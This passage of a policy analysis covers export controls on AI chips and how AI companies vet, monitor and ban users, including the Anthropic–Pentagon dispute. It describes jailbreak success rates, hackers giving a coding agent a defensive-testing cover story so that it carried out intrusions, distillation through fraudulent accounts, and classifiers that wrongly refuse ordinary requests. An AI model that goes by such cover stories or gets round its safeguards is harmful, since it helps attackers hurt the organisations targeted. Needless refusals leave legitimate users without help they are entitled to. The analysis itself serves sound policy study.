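| Buy 2,000 from the United States for a site in Shenzhen | Yes | Case by case, with the nine certifications |
| Buy 2,000 for its own site in Japan | Yes | Presumption of denial |
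| Rent 2,000 in a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case |
| Rent 700 in the same data centre | No, if no other control applies | None |

The company gets a more favourable review for chips it takes home to China, where BIS has trouble carrying out checks, than for chips it would own in Japan, a US ally. Part of the difference is that direct exports count towards the volume cap and are subject to the tariff, but the result is still strange if the aim is to know what happens to the chips.

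The two routes also affect each other. Tang and Tran expected that easier access to H200s in China would reduce demand for rented chips, and that tighter rules on renting would push companies towards buying hardware, legally or from smugglers. A company that loses its rental in Southeast Asia may therefore apply for H200s or go to the black market. BIS would see the application but probably not a black-market purchase.

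### Five countries and an American exception

The November rule separately requires a licence for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, regardless of who the buyer's customers are. A Malaysian university that wants a few dozen H100s for its own research needs a licence, even though it would be far below the limit in section 744.24.

This requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exclusion does not cover section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence to let Chinese customers exceed the limit there.

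The exclusion is defensible because US authorities can more easily demand an American company's records and punish it. But where a company is headquartered is only a rough guide to how carefully it screens its tenants, and the exclusion gives American firms a commercial advantage in one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

BIS also used headquarters location in a third part of the rule, which covers chip factories. Under an earlier rule, a factory that makes certain advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that they are restricted AI chips until someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. Here, the capability threshold depends partly on jurisdiction, because the designer's country affects what the factory must assume about the chip's performance.

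### Support and criticism

Members of Congress had wanted action on rented chips for some time. The House had already passed a bill on remote access introduced by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

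The countries on the list were polite but worried. According to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. In effect, she was asking for a rule about actors instead of one about jurisdictions. The government had not yet estimated the economic damage, but *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom.

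Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told its data centres to comply with the US AI chip rules. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that closer scrutiny could slow growth. American companies may also take over some of the projects that local firms can no longer supply, which would keep the data centres in the region but reduce local ownership. Neither prediction can be tested yet.

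Other objections concern how the government made the rule. It runs to 132 pages (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it took effect before the public had the usual chance to comment. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had publicly complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. A rule written quickly by people who do not normally write export rules may well need corrections.

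The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the 12 million limit and how BIS adds up linked sites.

### What the extra conditions buy

The earlier example of 1,000 buyers gives a rough idea of when a combination is worth the trouble. The country ban stopped 18 of 20 misusers and refused 300 honest buyers. If each misuser who gets through causes harm of 100B, where B is the benefit of one honest sale, the harm and lost benefit under the ban total 500B.

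Suppose the government now applies the ban only to large orders, and that 240 of the 300 honest buyers and six of the 18 misusers place small ones. The narrower rule refuses 60 honest buyers and stops 12 misusers. Suppose also that a misuser with a small order does only 10B of harm, while the two misusers outside the banned country place large orders and still do 100B each. The total cost is then

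(2 × 100B) + (6 × 10B) + 60B = 320B,

which is clearly better than 500B. But if small orders are just as dangerous as large ones, the cost is 860B. And if two of the 12 large misusers learn to split their orders, it rises from 320B to 520B, and the plain ban is the better rule again. A quantity condition thus improves a ban only if harm really grows with quantity and splitting is difficult.

Both are plausible for training the largest models, the danger the November rule is best suited to address, but much less plausible for military work that needs only a few hundred chips.

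How a rule joins its conditions also matters. Section 744.24 joins them with "and", so a transaction that fails any one of them falls outside the section. This spares many harmless customers, but a misuser can avoid the section in several ways, such as staying under the limit or hiding the parent company. The licence requirement for the five countries is joined to section 744.24 with "or". It catches some transactions that the section misses, but it also puts every non-American buyer in those countries through licensing. The rule as a whole is therefore less precise than the section alone.

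Complexity can erase a combined rule's remaining precision. An operator in Osaka that rents to Chinese companies has to identify its tenants' parent companies, add up their computing power across linked sites, and do both again whenever a tenant grows or changes hands. Turning away Chinese customers altogether may be cheaper. The New York Fed study of American suppliers suggests this can happen. If many operators do this, a rule written to allow small rentals will in effect ban companies based on where they are headquartered.

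The 1996 rule suggests that a condition is worth adding if the company applying it can check it. Exporters could easily apply the rule's performance limit, but they had to guess whether a buyer was military, and that condition failed. Under the November rule, quantity is a good condition for the data-centre operator, which already meters usage for billing, but a poor one for the chip supplier, which has to predict what the operator's customers will rent. The most useful part of section 744.24 is therefore probably the duty on operators to get a licence when their customers change, though it depends on BIS finding out about operators that do not apply.

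The limit of 12 million will become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. It already corresponds to only about four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, and chips twice as fast would reduce that to about two. BIS will then have to choose between requiring licences for fairly ordinary rentals and raising the limit, which would let Chinese customers rent more computing power without a licence.

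## How AI companies decide who may use a model

Most people who use AI send requests to a model hosted by its developer, and the developer decides who gets an account. Sanctions law and occasional government orders limit that choice, but otherwise companies set their own rules. They use the same three approaches as export officials: they refuse some countries, vet some users and hold back some models.

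### Countries and owners

In June 2026 OpenAI listed 188 countries and territories where customers may use its API. Any place not on the list is unsupported, and OpenAI publishes no separate list of places it refuses. The unsupported places include China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Belarus and Venezuela. A customer who uses the API in an unsupported place, or offers it to others there, may lose their account.

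OpenAI's list of supported countries differs from the US chip rules. Afghanistan, Libya and Sudan are under US arms embargoes, so a data centre there would need a licence for advanced chips and would probably not get one. OpenAI supports all three countries, so a programmer in Tripoli can use a model running on chips that a company there probably could not import.

A country list depends on where the customer uses the service, but Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from restricted regions kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since 4 September 2025, Anthropic has refused organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies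 headquartered in such regions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales in this way.

The test resembles BIS's Affiliates Rule, which followed three weeks later. But the test applies to every parent company in an unsupported region, while BIS counts only owners on its lists.

One reason Anthropic gave is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its employees want and wherever its subsidiaries are. It also said a subsidiary could build applications that end up serving the military, or use Claude, Anthropic's model, to train a competing one. Legal compulsion is the best argument for looking at owners, because a government can pressure a subsidiary through its parent. But the rule is worded so broadly that it covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned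 by the Chinese company Geely, even if Volvo only wants help with its spare-parts catalogue. The concern about competing models is also partly commercial, not only about security.

The two tests can give different results for the same user. The Canadian engineer from the earlier example, who works in London for a company with a parent in Shenzhen, is in a supported country but has an excluded employer. Her location is much easier to check than her employer's ownership. An internet connection gives some indication of where a user is, but someone has to look up the company to find a shareholder in Shenzhen.

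### ChatGPT in countries without access

*Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether a country block had kept scientists from using ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer the chatbot in countries including China and Russia, so if the block had worked, papers from those countries should have shown few traces of it.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve". The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish abstracts written before ChatGPT's release from versions that ChatGPT had polished. They validated it partly on papers whose authors had disclosed using AI, and it outperformed two commercial detectors. They ran it on preprints, which are papers that scientists post before journal review. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

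Chinese chatbots probably don't explain the gap, because it appeared before the first major legal one was widely available. Demand is a better explanation, since scientists who write English as a second language have more reason to want a polishing tool. Their use might have been even higher without the block. To test this, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in the restricted ones.

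This does not mean that blocking ChatGPT made it more popular, because the comparison cannot account for every difference between countries, and an editing service or a co-author abroad could have polished some of the papers. But the block clearly did not come close to stopping educated users who wanted the tool. The study describes 2023, when ChatGPT was new and companies checked users much less. Newer evidence comes mostly from the companies' own account records and concerns more serious uses than polishing abstracts.

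### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a developer's model to acquire abilities that would take far longer to develop independently.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the accounts violated its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

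| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for about 1% of the total. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

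Anthropic later made a larger accusation in a letter to US lawmakers. According to Lawfare, the letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a secondhand summary of Anthropic's findings published in September, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges and also names Zhipu and Xiaomi. On 30 September, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

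The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had responded when TechInformed published its account in February, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published its article in June. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". China's Ministry of Commerce replied to an advisory by several US agencies in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too.

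The ministry is right about the technique, but its point does not rebut the charge of opening accounts under false pretences. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and campaigns for chip controls. It argues that copying explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof the controls have failed. Its evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot examine the underlying account records.

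A check on individual accounts would have missed most of this. The Alibaba campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic concedes that its example of a typical request, which asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, may look harmless on its own. The purpose became visible only when thousands of accounts sent variations of the same request.

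These figures do not measure how well the country restriction works overall, because nobody can count the Chinese companies that saw Claude was unavailable and chose another model. The restriction probably stops customers with only a mild interest. A laboratory that can save months of research has much more reason to persist, so the restriction may be least effective against the users it was partly meant to stop. Anthropic's response also affected other people. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these most often.

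### Identity checks

A company that does not trust users' apparent location can ask them to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for certain features and for accounts flagged by its safety systems. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images.

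If the check fails, the user can try again and then ask Anthropic to review the case. Anthropic says most failures come from poor photographs or unsuitable documents.

Identity checks can also help enforce rules based on jurisdiction, since a passport shows nationality. After the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

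### Trusted access for security work

Security specialists often need help with work that looks like an attack, as researchers found when governments tried to control intrusion software. AI companies block many requests for such help from the public, but trusted-access schemes relax the blocks for users who pass a review.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

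| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

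Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity and describe their work, and organisations must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or membership of an international forum of incident-response teams. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

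Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Applicants who fail keep access to the public models and any lower tier they qualify for, and can reapply after seven days.

By default, approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the firm's customers prompt the model directly. These limits are the private equivalent of a ban on re-exports, because an approved firm could otherwise pass the model's abilities on to people Anthropic has not vetted.

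OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's newest leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps the standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Red members can also use the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

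A verified individual bug hunter can therefore use Anthropic's strongest line of models, Claude Mythos, for defensive work, whereas OpenAI reduces refusals for the same person only on less capable models.

OpenAI also asks individuals to have a paid plan, proof that they are at least 18 and a physical security key (a small device that confirms a login). The scheme is unavailable in some regions. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, although OpenAI sometimes lets the applicant try again. Applicants it refuses can still use ChatGPT with the normal restrictions.

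Mistakes happen under such a system. OpenAI withdrew access from some individual Blue members because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and invited them to reapply without promising approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes getting into Anthropic's programme immediately but failing OpenAI's verification after passing the identity check. The researcher had no way to learn whether this was an error or a deliberate decision. A single complaint cannot show how often this happens.

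### Biology

The biology schemes are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove its identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. It must also name someone responsible for detecting misuse by insiders, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If somebody breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

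In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models. The next month, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, for researchers who need Mythos. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and planned to open the program more widely.

Checking whether a user's stated purpose fits their institution's mission is like checking whether a chip order fits the buyer's line of business. A harmful request can pass either check if it resembles legitimate work. A vaccine institute has good reason to ask how a virus evades the immune system, so an employee who meant to do harm could ask the same question without raising suspicion.

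### Models for selected partners

A company can also decide that a model is too capable for the public and choose who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government through Project Glasswing. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says Anthropic had reported that the model, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. HSF Kramer cites reports that in June, at the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a smaller group of approved organisations.

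The argument for this is that it gives defenders a head start. A browser maker can find and fix flaws in its browser before attackers have a model that finds them just as quickly. It also means that nobody has to predict what a hundred million users would do with the model.

The drawback is that everyone else goes without the model's harmless uses too. By September Anthropic had a narrower method. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced one model under two names with different safeguards, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. If a Fable user asks for an exploit or for help with professional biology, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Fable users can look for software flaws but cannot write programs that exploit them. These limits apply to particular kinds of task, so they don't affect a tax adviser's work.

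Access to Anthropic's Mythos models has widened quickly. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen partners. About six months later, in October, individuals on paid plans became able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through Defense Access. That model had been available only to a set of US organisations when it launched in September. Individual members still face more safeguards than professional attack teams do.

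The value of a head start depends on how soon attackers can get something similar elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026 and that anyone can download without vetting. When testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so for about 20. It came closer to the closed models in a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest of them. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows roughly what an unrestricted user could do. Withholding a closed model therefore still prevented a good deal of harm from advanced exploits, but less from attacks on poorly defended networks.

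### Who is left out

These schemes favour established organisations. An independent researcher who develops exploits to prove that flaws are real cannot apply for Red Team Access, no matter how good her record is. A testing firm founded six months ago cannot use the route for small firms, though it may qualify through a recognised credential. Promising to cover OpenAI's legal costs is routine for a drug company with lawyers but would alarm a start-up with four employees.

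This preference is defensible because a known organisation has more to lose if it misuses the model, and Anthropic can review one application instead of 75. Large defenders also protect more people. But independent researchers find many of the flaws that organisations miss, and a scheme that admits only organisations loses some of that work.

Identity checks, prices and regional restrictions can all keep people in poor countries from using a model. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Few of them would have applied for advanced cyber tools, so the price of a subscription and a security key, or living in an unsupported region, probably excludes more potential applicants. A hospital in a poor country may run the same vulnerable software as one in Boston but be unable to use the same model to check it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that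 governments without leading domestic AI developers depend on access that a company or its home government can withdraw within days. They suggest that these countries negotiate guarantees and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

A rejected applicant loses less than a company refused a chip licence, because it can still use the ordinary models. Better safeguards also reduce the need to apply. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 intervene about 60% less often per session of its coding tool than those on Fable 5. A small firm benefits from this without having to prove its eligibility.

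### Whether vetting reveals purpose

An identity check confirms an applicant's name. A security certificate or a credit for finding a flaw shows that the applicant does security work, which makes an innocent purpose more likely. Neither shows why the applicant wants a particular exploit today. If the target is a bank, the key question is whether the bank agreed. Anthropic rightly asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this still relies on the applicant's word.

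OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards. Vetting can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't reveal anyone's purpose. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 applicants are misusers, and that each honest user does an amount of good B while each misuser does 100B of harm. If the review turns away 15 misusers and 200 honest applicants who lack the right documents, the remaining 780 honest users produce 780B of benefit and the five misusers do 500B of harm, for a net gain of 280B. Admitting everyone would produce a net loss of 1,020B. But if the misusers obtain better documents and ten get through, the harm rises to 1,000B and exceeds the benefit.

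Vetting also makes it easier to hold a user responsible. Someone who has shown a passport cannot return under a new email address as easily as an anonymous user, and the company can tell the police whom it dealt with. This should deter people with careers to protect, but it does much less against a foreign intelligence service or a thief who takes over an approved account. Both companies' schemes include security keys and expiring passwords to help prevent such theft.

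## How AI companies police use after granting access

A company that hosts an AI model handles every request to it, so it keeps receiving evidence of what users do after they get access. A chip exporter, by contrast, usually learns nothing more about a customer once the chips have shipped. The hosting company sees more of the end use than any other seller of AI technology, but still only part of it.

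### From a request to a ban

Suppose someone with an ordinary paid account asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. The usage policy the user accepted at signup forbids attacking computer systems without the owner's permission. By itself, this acceptance is only a promise, like the written statement a chip buyer gives an exporter.

Developers train models to decline some requests, but users can often get around this training with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* cites research in which professional testers defeated the safeguards more than 70% of the time.

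Companies use classifiers, smaller models that score requests and replies for signs of forbidden content. These run while the main model is answering, so they can stop a reply partway through. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. They reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

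Even with error rates this low, most flags will be wrong if misuse is rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. At those rates, the classifiers would flag 956 harmful requests and about 38,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 41 would be right. This is a good reason to respond to a single flag with a blocked answer or a closer look rather than an immediate ban.

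The closer look covers the account's whole history, which corrects stray errors but can make some honest users look worse. False flags are not random, and someone who teaches computer security may set off the same classifier all day. If false flags were random, an honest user who sent 200 requests would get 0.76 of them on average, and fewer than one such user in 100 million would get ten.

Reviewers also can only read text that the company has kept. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. It normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. OpenAI kept logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. If nothing in a slow campaign is flagged early, reviewers may have few records of it.

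The company can then warn the user, suspend the account or close it. A banned user may come back with another account.

### What the records leave out

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and replies | The topic, and any reason the user gives | Whether the reason is true |
| Timing and volume | Automation, or several accounts working together | Whether the work is authorised |
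| Payment and connection details | Links between accounts, a likely country | Who is really behind the account |

The company also does not see how the output is used. If a model writes a program, the company has a copy but does not know whether anyone ran it, or on whose computers.

The company hosting a model can see more of the end use when the model works as an agent, because the results of each step come back to the model and the records may include the target and what happened to it. The company sees more as users hand over more of their work to agents.

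### Two identical requests

Two people give a model the same description of a hospital's server and ask which flaws would let an outsider in and how to confirm the most serious one. One works for the hospital, and the other wants to steal patient records and demand a ransom. The same answer would be most helpful to both, but only one has the hospital's permission, and the AI company has no record of it.

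Asking users whether they have permission does not distinguish a hospital's employee from a thief, because both will say yes. The company therefore has to decide which kinds of help are too dangerous to give to strangers. Anthropic, for example, blocks exploit writing in Fable 5.1. The policy forbids harmful intent, but the safeguard blocks the topic whatever the user's intent, so it stops the employee as well as the thief. Trusted access restores some of the blocked help to users who pass a review.

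In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this happened because the agency was using the general model instead of one built for government. Anthropic solved the problem by working with its partners to adapt the service to the CDC's mission and expertise, which meant considering who the customer was as well as what the prompts said.

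### Espionage and influence campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told the agent that it was doing defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. The hackers stepped in at a few decision points. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

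Anthropic detected the campaign in September. It says it spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. At the peak, the agent sent thousands of requests, often several a second. This speed shows automation, but an authorised tester might also use automation, so speed alone is not enough to show that the users were lying about doing defensive work.

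The case supports both sides of the argument about monitoring. The hackers used a cover story to get past the safeguards, and some victims lost data before Anthropic acted. But Anthropic could see whom the agent was attacking and warn them, which a company that had sold the hackers a server could not have done.

Influence campaigns are harder to recognise, because they consist mostly of ordinary writing. Suppose a government's agents set up a research centre abroad as a front and hire local staff, who use a chatbot to write its reports. If the staff do not know that the government is behind the centre, even honest answers to the AI company's questions would not reveal the reports' purpose.

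The agents could also publish opinion articles under the name of an invented journalist. A real journalist could publish the same text, so such an article is deceptive only because of its false byline. A company looking at a single draft can't tell that the author doesn't exist.

The details of the espionage case come from Anthropic itself. They show that monitoring can uncover serious misuse, but not how much goes undetected.

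### Mistaken bans

Anthropic (2026) reported more than twice as many bans in the second half of 2025 as Anthropic (2025) had reported for the first half.

| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% |

In the second half of the year, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some honest users never appeal and reviewers can repeat the original mistake. If every banned user had been as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, about 47,000 bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since people with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal.

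The totals are also a poor measure of dangerous use. Anthropic can ban accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its regional restrictions, and one person can lose hundreds of accounts. The totals leave out people who kept their accounts but could not get a legitimate question answered. The classifier example suggests that blocking legitimate questions is the more common error.

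### The customer Anthropic cannot watch

Anthropic has much less information about its military customers. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov models through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. A safeguard on these models scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Department's prompts or alter a model once it is deployed.

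Anthropic's usage policy for the Department permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a "purely contractual limit". In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said such a use would not have violated either prohibition.

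In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

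The Department mainly argues that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out and that a supplier should not have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. He also wrote that Anthropic might change the model's behavior during a military operation. Thayer (2026) defends the Department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

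Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The Department treated the executive's question as a reason not to trust the company, but asking a contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how the military was using its model,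 since it could not see the prompts.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts, because the Department had relied on two different laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Department, 2–1 |
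| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the day after the formal designation Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a contract. She stressed that the Department could choose another supplier, but said the broader punishment was illegal.

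The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and the Department cannot keep using an old one forever. The judges found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

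The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. Export officials make the same choice when they restrict a category of buyers because checking each one would take too long, although in Hegseth's case the customer excluded the supplier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive, subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

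The fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation looks weak, since the company cannot reach deployed models. The concern about future versions is more reasonable, but it applies to any company that trains an AI model for the military. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That supports testing every supplier's models but does little to explain why Anthropic was a special risk.

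Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling was still in effect after the D.C. Circuit decision, but the designation under the 2018 law also remains. By early October the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has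 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

### Conduct or categories

A company that can monitor use can wait to see what a user does before restricting them. A Chinese hospital or an independent security researcher can keep an account if they use it lawfully, whereas a country ban or a strict vetting scheme may exclude them from the start. When the company finds misuse, it can also look for the same pattern in other accounts.

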